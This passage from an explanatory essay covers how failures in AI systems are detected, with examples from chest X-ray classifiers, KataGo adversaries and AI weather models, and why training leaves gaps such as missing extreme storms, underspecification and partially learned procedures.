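Most police forces and hospitals say that a person makes the final decision. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that specially trained operators will check every match from the new service. These checks depend on the operator's skill, and they are difficult because the program has already picked out the faces that look most alike. On a test of this kind in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers scored 76%, forensic examiners 69% and students 46%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that most known cases of wrongful matches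 and arrests have involved people who are not white. But it also describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail after a false match linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

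## How brittle and biased failures are found

Most of the failures described so far did not show up in a system's ordinary results. Somebody had to train an opponent, test a program at another hospital or work backwards from an accident. These methods reveal different faults, so a system that passes one can easily fail another.

An imaginary program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays helps to compare them. It matches radiologists on images from the hospital that supplied its training images, but it has four faults that its developers have not noticed. It relies partly on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so it often misses the condition in untreated patients. Its alarm threshold is too high for images from the portable X-ray machines at another hospital. It misses many collapsed lungs in patients with strongly curved spines. Changes in brightness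 too slight to see can reverse its answer.

### No failures in n tests

The simplest method is to run a system on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. If it makes none, its true failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose the rate is p and the n tests are independent, so that one result does not affect the chance of another. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n

The failure rate p at which n independent tests have a 5% chance of showing no failures is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for any n above 30, but warn that a complication nobody has seen yet may still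 happen.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a group of hospitals that reads a million X-rays a year could still see 3,000 failures. After a million tests without a failure, the limit falls to about three in a million, or three failures a year for the same hospitals. The true rate may be far lower than either limit.

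The relevant n is often smaller than the total number of cases tested. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, the limit on the program's miss rate for collapsed lungs is 3%. The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also works for subgroups. If 40 of the patients with collapsed lungs have curved spines, the limit for that subgroup is 7.5%. Ten X-rays of one patient do not count as ten independent tests. A system that answers partly at random, as most language models do, may need several tries at each input.

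Someone also has to notice the failures. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Errors in the labels used to score the X-ray program can also hide the cases it missed.

Even a perfect answer key cannot extend the result beyond the distribution that supplied the tests. Let B be the set of inputs on which the system fails. With 95% confidence, a clean test shows that

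P(x is in B) ≤ 3/n, with x drawn from D

An adversary does not draw from D, so failure depends on whether the adversary can find a member of B and bring it about. The formula accounts for neither. A Go program could lose nearly every game to someone who knew how to build rings, even if it had won a million games against ordinary opponents.

### Searching for the worst case

Testers have to attack a program themselves to find out what an adversary could do. In a game, they can train an opponent against a frozen copy of the program, as researchers did with KataGo. With images, they start with a picture the program classifies correctly and calculate how each pixel affects the score. They then change the pixels slightly in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely, and repeat until the answer changes or they reach a set limit. The share of images the program still classifies correctly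 is its robust accuracy.

A successful search proves that a fault exists, because anyone can run the same input and see the same mistake, but an unsuccessful search proves much less. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that nobody has the computing power to check every possible change to an image, so an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Searches that use a trained opponent in a game are one-sided in the same way. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, add that a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that testers using the standard method cannot tell which.

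In Go, for example, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo. Three of the intermediate versions did unusually well against the adversaries trained to beat them, so they appeared more robust than the final version. But the ninth adversary beat all three, and the researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

Different search methods also miss different weaknesses. The opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained for poker exploited a player who acts at random far more fully than one who always calls. The local best response was more effective against the player who always calls, winning 99% of what was available, compared with 65% against the random player.

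It therefore makes sense to use several methods. Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks on each image and keep the smallest change that fools the network. They count queries, each of which is one pass through the network in either direction. For one way of measuring the size of a change, the pool matched or beat the standard set of attacks on 8 of 13 defended networks with 4,000 queries per image, and on all 13 with 12,000. They also recommend testing many sizes of change, because rankings based on a single limit are unstable. On a standard collection of small photographs, changing the limit moved 17 defences by at least five places. A pool can still miss smaller changes that an attack outside it could find.

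Some ways of finding failures take much less computation than training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of game situations in which a finished program plays badly. It requires no training and works with any type of program, but a real opponent may be unable to bring about the situations it finds.

A search of this kind would quickly expose the X-ray program's sensitivity to brightness. This sensitivity matters if someone might tamper with the images, for instance to support a false insurance claim, but accidental changes are unlikely to match the exact pattern an attack computes. The search would probably miss problems involving drains or spines, because it looks for the smallest harmful change, which is unlikely to include adding a tube to the image.

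### Testing on new data

A test that takes less work is to run the finished system unchanged, including its alarm threshold, on data from another hospital, a later year or an altered task. Most of the work is in getting reliable answers for the new cases to check the system's output against.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Both networks still ranked patients well. The convolutional network's AUC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the labels there were better.

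The thresholds did not transfer nearly as well. At NIH, the convolutional network had found 42.4% of patients with fluid in the lungs, but at Stanford it found 0.8%. For enlarged hearts, the figure fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The network still ranked patients well for both conditions, with AUCs above 0.82, so a report that gave only the AUC would not have shown that it missed almost every Stanford patient with fluid in the lungs.

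A threshold can also be too low, which makes a program diagnose disease in healthy patients. In *NeuroPlast*, a program trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou was 97.9% accurate on images from the same source, but 79.5% accurate on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It found 99.4% of the pneumonia cases there, but cleared only 59.4% of the healthy patients.

The drop in performance varies widely. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* combined 82 studies of programs for intensive care. The average AUC fell by only 0.037 on data from new hospitals, but individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The chest X-ray networks in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points on two outside collections. A good result at one new hospital is therefore stronger evidence about that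 hospital than about the next one.

A program may do badly on new patients because they are harder to diagnose, because the answer key is worse, or because the program relied on a shortcut. Testers can rule out the first explanation by altering tasks. Blüml and colleagues argue that the altered tasks should be no harder for people, because a program that has learned the right skill may still do worse on a harder task. One of their changes moves the shields in the game Space Invaders by one or three pixels, which players often don't notice.

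A test at the second hospital would reveal the imaginary program's bad threshold, and staff could reset it using local images with reliable diagnoses. The test would reveal the reliance on drains only if that hospital X-rayed more patients before treating them than the first did. If both hospitals treated most patients before X-raying them, the program would do well at both.

### Changing one thing at a time

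A paired test can show that a particular feature of an input causes a failure. The tester makes two versions of the input that differ only in that feature and compares the model's answers, as the German researchers did with surgical ink on moles.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a score. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, after pasting a hospital's initials onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. The score is

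P(answer with the initials is "before puberty", given that the answer without them is something else)

They treat a network as relying on the initials if the score is above 85%, and as normal if it is below 10%.

Suppose a tester takes 200 X-rays on which the imaginary program correctly raised an alarm and edits out the drain. The alarm disappears in 70 of them. To check whether the editing itself caused this, the tester also erases a strip of the same size elsewhere in each image. Only 4 alarms disappear, so the drain must account for most of the 70. The whole test might take a day, but someone has to suspect the drain first. If the tester had edited out the patients' necklaces instead, the test would have missed the problem.

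Covering part of the image lets researchers test a network with a less specific suspicion of what it relies on. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks could still classify chest X-rays and eye photographs with the medically relevant parts hidden. A program that can diagnose a collapsed lung with both lungs covered must be using other information in the image. That information may be legitimate, because a badly collapsed lung can push the heart to one side. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to interpret masked X-rays too.

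### Groups with names and groups without

Testers can also break the results down by recorded features such as age, sex or type of scanner. This takes little work if the records exist, but testing many groups produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about 5 of 100 groups will look different by chance even if the program performs equally well on all of them.

The imaginary hospital's records do not list curved spines, so breaking down results by recorded group would not reveal that weakness. Slice discovery automatically searches for unrecorded groups, called slices, on which a model does badly. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends one influential method, *Domino* (2022), from images to written reports and scanner records.

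Their procedure starts by running the program on cases with known answers. A separate model turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups similar cases on which the program makes similar mistakes. Finally, the software looks for words that are more common in the reports and records of a failing group than in those of correctly classified cases with the same diagnosis. If the word that stood out most were "scoliosis" (a curved spine), the developers would have a good clue to what the failures have in common.

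Nobody knows all the weak groups in a real program, so Liu and colleagues planted some through the training data. They trained one set of networks on data in which tubes and other devices were misleadingly associated with healthy lungs, another on data with very few side views of enlarged hearts, and a third on data with some wrong labels. The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked cases in a discovered group that belonged to the planted one.

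| Information used | Misleading devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Images and scanner records | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Scanner records | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| Reports and scanner records | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| All mistakes, without grouping | 47% | 30% | 67% |

The method did best on rare side views, partly because the scanner records include the view. It was barely useful for wrong labels, where about half of the versions tested did no better than the ungrouped list of mistakes. Each test set had 300 cases, 60 of them from the weak group, and results improved when the researchers increased the weak group to 90. If a weakness affected 3 patients in 300, there would probably be no group for the method to find.

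Both the records and the lists of numbers can leave out the causes of a model's mistakes. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), who work for the medical AI company AZmed, point out that networks learn to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so a network's internal values may not reflect the quirks that cause its mistakes. They instead grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, which depends on the scanner and on later processing. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and shares of ill patients, in some cases nearly twice as much. Results were often much worse for images with an unusual balance, but on one Spanish dataset they were better for two of the three conditions. An unusual balance is therefore a reason to check an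 image, but it doesn't prove that the model's answer is wrong.

A group that looks meaningful may not reflect a real weakness. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) asked 15 people to use such tools. They did somewhat better than with a random sample of mistakes, but different people drew different conclusions from the same group. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the program did not necessarily do badly on all images of that type. This happens because the software looks for failing cases and may leave out similar ones that the program got right, as *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) explains. If the software finds a dozen collapsed lungs that the program missed in patients with curved spines, the developers still need to identify all such patients and work out the error rate.

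### Checking against exact answers

In some games a solver can prove the right answer, so testers need not rely on experts or a stronger program. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to problems about whether a group of stones can survive.

To prove that a group lives, the solver must find an answer to every move the opponent might try. Checking every move on the board would take far too long, so the solver works out a relevance zone, an area that contains everything the defence depends on, and treats the opponent's moves outside it as passes. With this method and a table of patterns it had already proved, the solver solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each.

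The proofs exposed errors in the neural network that guided the search. In one position that Black could win, the network rated White's prospects at 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. The problem involved a rare trick in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the emptied space to capture the opponent's stones in return. Shih and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of it. In another problem, the network rated the losing side at 0.99, and further search brought the figure down to −0.95. The network was small and trained for such problems, so these errors are not evidence about KataGo.

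In one problem, the solver also proved that a move worked although the book's answer key gave a different move as the only correct answer. In another, it chose a move that the book rejects for saving too little territory. The solver had been asked only whether the stones would live, and it proved that they would, but a human player would also want the larger territory.

A solver's proof is the strongest evidence any of these methods can provide, but few tasks allow one. Even in this study, the solver could not finish 23 of the problems within the time limit, and a fight over a large ring involves much more of the board. Medicine has no equivalent proof, though the imaginary program's answers could be checked more reliably against CT scans, which show small lung collapses that X-rays may miss.

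### Looking inside the network

An attribution map, or heatmap, colours the parts of an image by their estimated influence on the program's answer. It takes seconds to make and does not require knowing the correct answer. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), maps showed that a skin cancer program was using the dark corners of some photographs. The paper also warns that a map centred on the growth does not show that the program is using medically meaningful features.

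A map of the imaginary program's shortcut would highlight the area a doctor would expect, because a chest drain lies inside the chest, close to the collapsed lung. The maps of the Pong agent misled people in much the same way.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps could warn of individual mistakes. For each alarm, they measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest and compared this with a simpler signal, the margin between the program's score and its threshold. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's alarms were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by map slightly raised the share of false alarms, from 63.6% to 64.8%. A rule that combined both signals and was tuned at NIH therefore gave the maps the wrong weight in Hanoi. At all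 three sites, the researchers could rule out any meaningful benefit from adding the maps.

Maps work better when people know what to look for. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, maps could confirm that a network relied on the pasted initials, but were less effective for a blurred background. They also sometimes highlighted the initials when the network ignored them. The researchers then asked 200 people to judge whether a program for naming dog breeds was ready for use. None of the three types of explanation tested helped people detect a shortcut they hadn't been told about.

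Yang and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers, to read patients' age, race and sex from a network's internal values. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show why a successful probe is weak evidence of a shortcut in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They removed the part of the internal values that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, then retrained the final step that identifies diseases.

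| Characteristic | How well a probe could read it (AUC) | Average loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing the traces of heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and age also did not narrow the performance gaps between the sexes or between age groups. This weakens the case for inferring shortcuts from what a network encodes. But Kim and colleagues removed only linear traces. A nonlinear probe could still recover a patient's sex almost perfectly, so a nonlinear disease classifier might still use it.

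Probes can also miss information that a network does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the values for each object with values from another image changed the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from these values, but the same swap did not change the answer. To learn whether a network uses something, testers therefore have to change it, inside the network or in the input. They can also use the method in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, which checks whether the gaps between groups get larger as networks encode more about a characteristic such as age.

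### Reconstructing an incident

After a harmful failure, investigators can use logs to find the cause. They need the original input, the software version, its settings and its output. They rerun the input to reproduce the failure, then change one element at a time until the failure stops. The SEC could trace Knight Capital's loss to one server because the firm's records showed which code each server had run.

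Suppose the imaginary program misses a collapsed lung and the patient nearly dies. If the hospital stored only the words "no collapsed lung", investigators can learn little about why. If it also stored the image and the score, a score of 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5 would suggest that the threshold was wrong, while 0.03 would suggest a deeper problem. Investigators could then draw a drain on the image, and if the score jumped to 0.9, they would have found that the program was using drains as a shortcut.

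This method starts from real harm, so the failure is already known to happen in practice. But one case does not show how common the fault is, and many failures are never investigated. For example, a patient with a missed collapsed lung may recover or go to a different hospital. Logs are also less informative about learned systems than about hand-written ones. They can show that a network gave a low score, but testers need the other methods to find out why.

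### Failures that users find

Testing before release can reveal failures before anyone gets hurt, and testers know how many cases they ran. But they can test only what they think of. Mineault and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies' benchmarks, which leave out many mental abilities, so weaknesses in those abilities often go unnoticed.

Users test a system in far more varied ways. Visitors to a public event found three ways to beat OpenAI's early Dota 2 program, and online Go players found new kinds of ring that David Wu then added to KataGo's training. Users also keep looking for failures for years, and the developer doesn't have to pay them.

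But user reports are a poor guide to how common a failure is. Ten complaints could come from a thousand uses or from a million, and nobody knows how many failures went unreported. For this reason, according to the same drug-safety review, regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a medicine's side effects are. Users also notice some errors much more easily than others. A doctor who looks at an X-ray after a false alarm will see that the lung is fine, but may never look again at one the program has cleared. A hospital can correct for this by having radiologists recheck a random sample of cleared images.

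### A patched example is not a repaired weakness

Once someone has found an input that a system fails on, developers can usually make the system handle it by adding it to the training data or writing a rule for it. However, the cause of the failure may remain and produce failures on other inputs.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from outside games and medicine. The researchers trained an attacker to fool a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer, and the attacker succeeded 91.2% of the time. After they retrained the network on such attacks, the same attacker succeeded only 16.2% of the time, and successes at the network's weakest point fell from 36,610 to 1,339. But a newly trained attacker found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. The retraining also lowered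 the network's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%.

Similarly, Tseng and colleagues report that further training brought the original adversary's win rate against the defended KataGo from zero back up to 92%, using only 8% as much computing power as the defence.

Some repairs carry over to related failures. In *HiBug2* (2025), a method for finding and fixing groups of images that a classifier handles poorly, fixing one group also improved results on groups that shared some of its features. The only way to know whether a repair has carried over is to test the repaired system on failures not used in the repair and to run a new search for failures. The old failing inputs are still worth keeping, because retesting on them shows whether a later update has brought the fault back.

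The imaginary program's developers might add 50 X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs to the training data. If the program then gets all 50 right, it may have stopped relying on drains, or it may have learned to recognise those 50 images. The developers should test it on untreated patients from other hospitals and repeat the paired test with drains edited out. They should also check whether it relies on breathing tubes or heart monitor leads, because a program that learned to look for one medical device may have learned to look for others.

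## Why training leaves gaps in a strong system

Developers need to know what caused a failure before they can predict whether a repair will also fix related failures. Training lowers a system's average error on the examples it receives, but that average can become very low while the system still makes large errors on some cases. Researchers have several explanations for these gaps, and they don't all imply that more data or a larger model would help.

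### Rare cases hardly move the average

Each step of training adjusts the network by an average over examples. If violent storms make up one example in 10,000, then

adjustment = 0.9999 × (average pull of ordinary examples) + 0.0001 × (average pull of storms)

where an example's pull is the change that would reduce the error on it. Even if storms pull 100 times as hard as ordinary weather, they account for only about 1% of the adjustment. A type of storm that is missing from the data contributes nothing.

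Weather forecasting is a good field for testing this explanation because researchers can remove one kind of event from decades of records and retrain the model. An AI weather model takes a snapshot of the global atmosphere, predicts the next one, usually six hours later, and repeats this from its own prediction. Most models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model.

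These models have brought large gains. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's hurricane model on storms from 2023 and 2024. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km, against 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based system, which is equivalent to about 30 hours of extra warning. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were also 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model. The study compared the model with other programs rather than human forecasters, so it does not show that the model is superhuman.

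### The withheld storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they trained 25 versions of a model called FourCastNet. Five were trained on all the data from 1979 to 2015. Another five were trained without any snapshot in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. Five control versions lost a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms. The remaining ten lost the strong storms of only one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

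The researchers then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. The networks trained without strong storms were as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the strongest storms. But their pressure forecasts barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted it would weaken.

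In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles an hour in one day. Almost all the forecasts from the fully trained networks and the control group reached Category 5 pressure. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa, and a forecaster would have had no warning that these forecasts were wrong.

This is the clearest evidence that missing cases can cause a specific failure without affecting the average. The control group rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. The experiment covered only one model and one type of weather, although Sun and colleagues expect similar models to have the same limit because they learn in a similar way.

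Networks trained without the strong storms of only one region did much better there. They predicted that every test storm would intensify, and for many storms their forecasts went well below 970. On 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the networks trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the fully trained ones. What the networks learned from tropical cyclones in one ocean therefore carried over to another. The deep winter storms of higher latitudes did not help, although they stayed in the training data and had equally low pressure. These storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from moist air rising over warm water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

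### Record-breaking weather

Later studies tested finished models on real record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with ECMWF's main physics-based model on local records for heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020. Most of the AI models did better on ordinary days, but the physics-based model did better on the records at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record.

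Besides rarity, the training objective may also be a reason. It penalised these models for the square of their error, and the forecast that minimises squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 40°C tomorrow and an 80% chance of 30°C. A model trained this way would forecast 32°C, even if it knew the odds exactly. If the record is 38°C, it would not forecast a new one. A physics-based model simulates one possible outcome, so it would forecast 40°C about one time in five.

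In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of score changed which models did best on records from 2022. The physics-based model won when they scored only the occasions on which a record fell. At longer ranges, the AI models won on a score that also penalised false alarms. The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, but 65% of the heat records it forecast never happened. Aurora, an AI model, missed 73%, but only 29% of those it forecast never happened. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, and differed mainly in how readily they predicted one. This does not fully refute the earlier result, because Zhang and colleagues had also looked at occasions on which a model forecast a record, and the physics-based model still did better.

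A model can avoid this averaging by producing an ensemble, a set of many possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI ensemble. The AI models also did better when checked against 5,778 weather stations, but their advantage was inconsistent against the ERA5 reanalysis dataset.

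Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that AI models have trouble beyond their training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that weather that is new in one place may be familiar to a model trained on the whole world. A local record is therefore a weak test of how a model handles weather outside its training data.

The training data can also be wrong. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a DeepMind ensemble located about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's did, but still underestimated peak winds. ERA5 itself underestimates them, partly because its grid is too coarse to represent the centre of a storm. Alet and colleagues addressed this by also training their hurricane model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. The database is about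 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of atmospheric data, so a small amount of well-chosen data can make a large difference.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024 the area around Dubai received about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the highest figure for that area in the data used to train two AI weather models, GraphCast and AIFS. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that both models had forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. They might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere.

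To find out, the researchers capped the rainfall in similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm in GraphCast's training data, and then trained the model further. It still predicted the right winds and pressure over Dubai, but its rainfall forecast dropped to slightly above 30 mm. The researchers conclude that the original forecast depended on storms in other regions. That is probably right, but the altered data trained GraphCast to predict little rain from such storms, so withholding the storms altogether would have been a cleaner test.

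GraphCast also underestimated some storms even though it had trained on similar ones with up to 126 mm of rain. It forecast 30 to 60 mm for five storms that each brought about 90 mm or more. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the error to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. A network with this bias smooths out small areas of very heavy rain, so adding more heavy storms to the training data might not be enough to correct its forecasts.

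### Equal scores, different rules

Training data can also fit several rules equally well. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, called this problem underspecification. They illustrate it with an epidemic. In its early days, the number of infected people grows roughly as

I(t) = I(0) · e^((β − γ)t)

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate of recovery. Early case counts reveal only the difference between the two. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day, the early curve is the same as with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.4. But in the standard simple model of an epidemic, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and only 6% in the second. Counting the early cases more accurately would not show which forecast to believe.

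The researchers found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its examples. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and about 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. Networks for detecting eye disease also performed about as well as one another on images from familiar types of camera, but differed more on images from a type missing from their training data.

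An ordinary test therefore cannot identify which copy will cope best with a change. But the differences between copies don't explain the whole drop in performance. Average accuracy fell from about 76% on ordinary images to about 20% on pixelated ones. All the copies did badly, and the differences between them were small compared with that drop.

Underspecification also differs from a case in which the data favour the wrong rule. Shape and position worked equally well for the network that told stars from moons, but a pneumonia network scores higher if it uses the hospital as a clue. More data of the same kind would not solve either problem. Images of stars and moons in new positions would show which rule is right, and X-rays from hospitals with different pneumonia rates would make the hospital a less useful clue.

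### Patterns that people do not use

By 2013 researchers knew that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that many of these mistakes come from patterns that do predict the right answer but that people don't use.

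A simple calculation shows how small changes to a picture can fool an accurate network. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, and each is on average 0.1 units brighter than a fixed level in pictures of cats and 0.1 units darker in pictures of dogs. Each pixel also varies independently from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single pixel identifies the animal correctly only 54% of the time, but the average of all 1,000 has a standard deviation of 0.03, so it is right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose an attacker darkens every pixel in the cat pictures by 0.2 units, a fifth of a pixel's standard deviation. The typical average falls from 0.1 to −0.1, and a network that relies on it gets 99.9% of those pictures wrong.

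In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that an existing network would give a particular wrong answer, then relabelled the photograph with that answer. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from a standard set of small images in ten categories. It got 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, where the visible content always pointed to a wrong answer, the network still got 44% right. The invisible changes must have contained patterns also found in ordinary photographs.

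Preetum Nakkiran and Eric Wallace raised two important objections. Nakkiran created adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing about ordinary photographs, so some adversarial examples are just errors. Wallace found that a network could also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, with the wrong labels left in place. This suggests that some of the new network's success came from copying what the first had learned, which its wrong answers partly reveal. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are just errors, but maintained that useful invisible patterns explain many others.

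The experiment supports the view that a network can be brittle because it has learned its data well. In that case, more photographs of the same kind would strengthen the pattern. Developers can discourage the network from using the pattern by also training it on adversarial examples, but this usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images.

### A procedure that works only in part

A network may also learn only part of the procedure that a task requires and still do very well on ordinary cases. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each solution paired a randomly scrambled board with the moves that a teaching program used to solve it. The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards, but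 it failed on a board that was one move from the solution. Given a solved board, it made several moves and then tried an illegal one. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

Bhatia explains that only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none that easy. Every training solution did pass through a board one move from the end, so the model had practised making a last move a million times, but only at the end of a long list of moves, never as the first move. The model had apparently learned to continue the teacher's solutions to scrambled boards rather than to solve boards in general.

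In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) built a task whose intermediate steps researchers can check exactly. In each round, the network sees a board with four records, each adding a weight to one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1, measured in twelfths, matters. A total of 12 or less makes the board low, 24 or more makes it high, and anything in between makes it neutral. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it as it was.

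The network has to predict the chances that the next board will be low, neutral or high. The chances are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the switch is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on. To predict reliably, the network therefore has to judge the total in slot 1 and keep track of the switch, but training corrects only its final prediction.

On ordinary sequences, three networks made almost perfect predictions. Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that knows the current board but ignores earlier ones. Tsiokos then tested them on constructed sequences, each with one high or low board followed by up to eight neutral ones. On the worst of these, the error was about

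½ · (|1/2 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/2|) = 0.25

which is what a network would get by giving the probabilities for the wrong switch position.

In a later version of the experiment, he checked all 24,435 possible boards. Three networks that differed only in their random seed misclassified 58, 328 and 87 boards. Of these 473 errors, 433 were on boards whose total was within one twelfth of a cutoff, 12 or 24. Boards this close to a cutoff made up about a fifth of the boards in ordinary training sequences, so they were not rare as a group, although some individual boards were. Adding more boards at the cutoffs did not reliably fix the errors.

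The way information reached the final prediction greatly affected the number of errors. Tsiokos trained some networks to report the slot totals as well, but their predictions did not use those totals. They misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When he fed the reported totals into the prediction, the errors fell to 117, 43 and 39. The training boards were the same, so gaps in coverage cannot explain the improvement.

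Even with exact totals, the networks' accuracy depended on how the totals were encoded. The networks misread at most 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. A network may therefore contain the right information and still not use it reliably.

These networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and each condition used three random seeds. Some failures remained unexplained, even when the network received exact totals. The experiment shows that a partial procedure can produce both a near-perfect average and specific failures, but it does not show how often this happens in large systems.

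### Self-play that avoids certain positions

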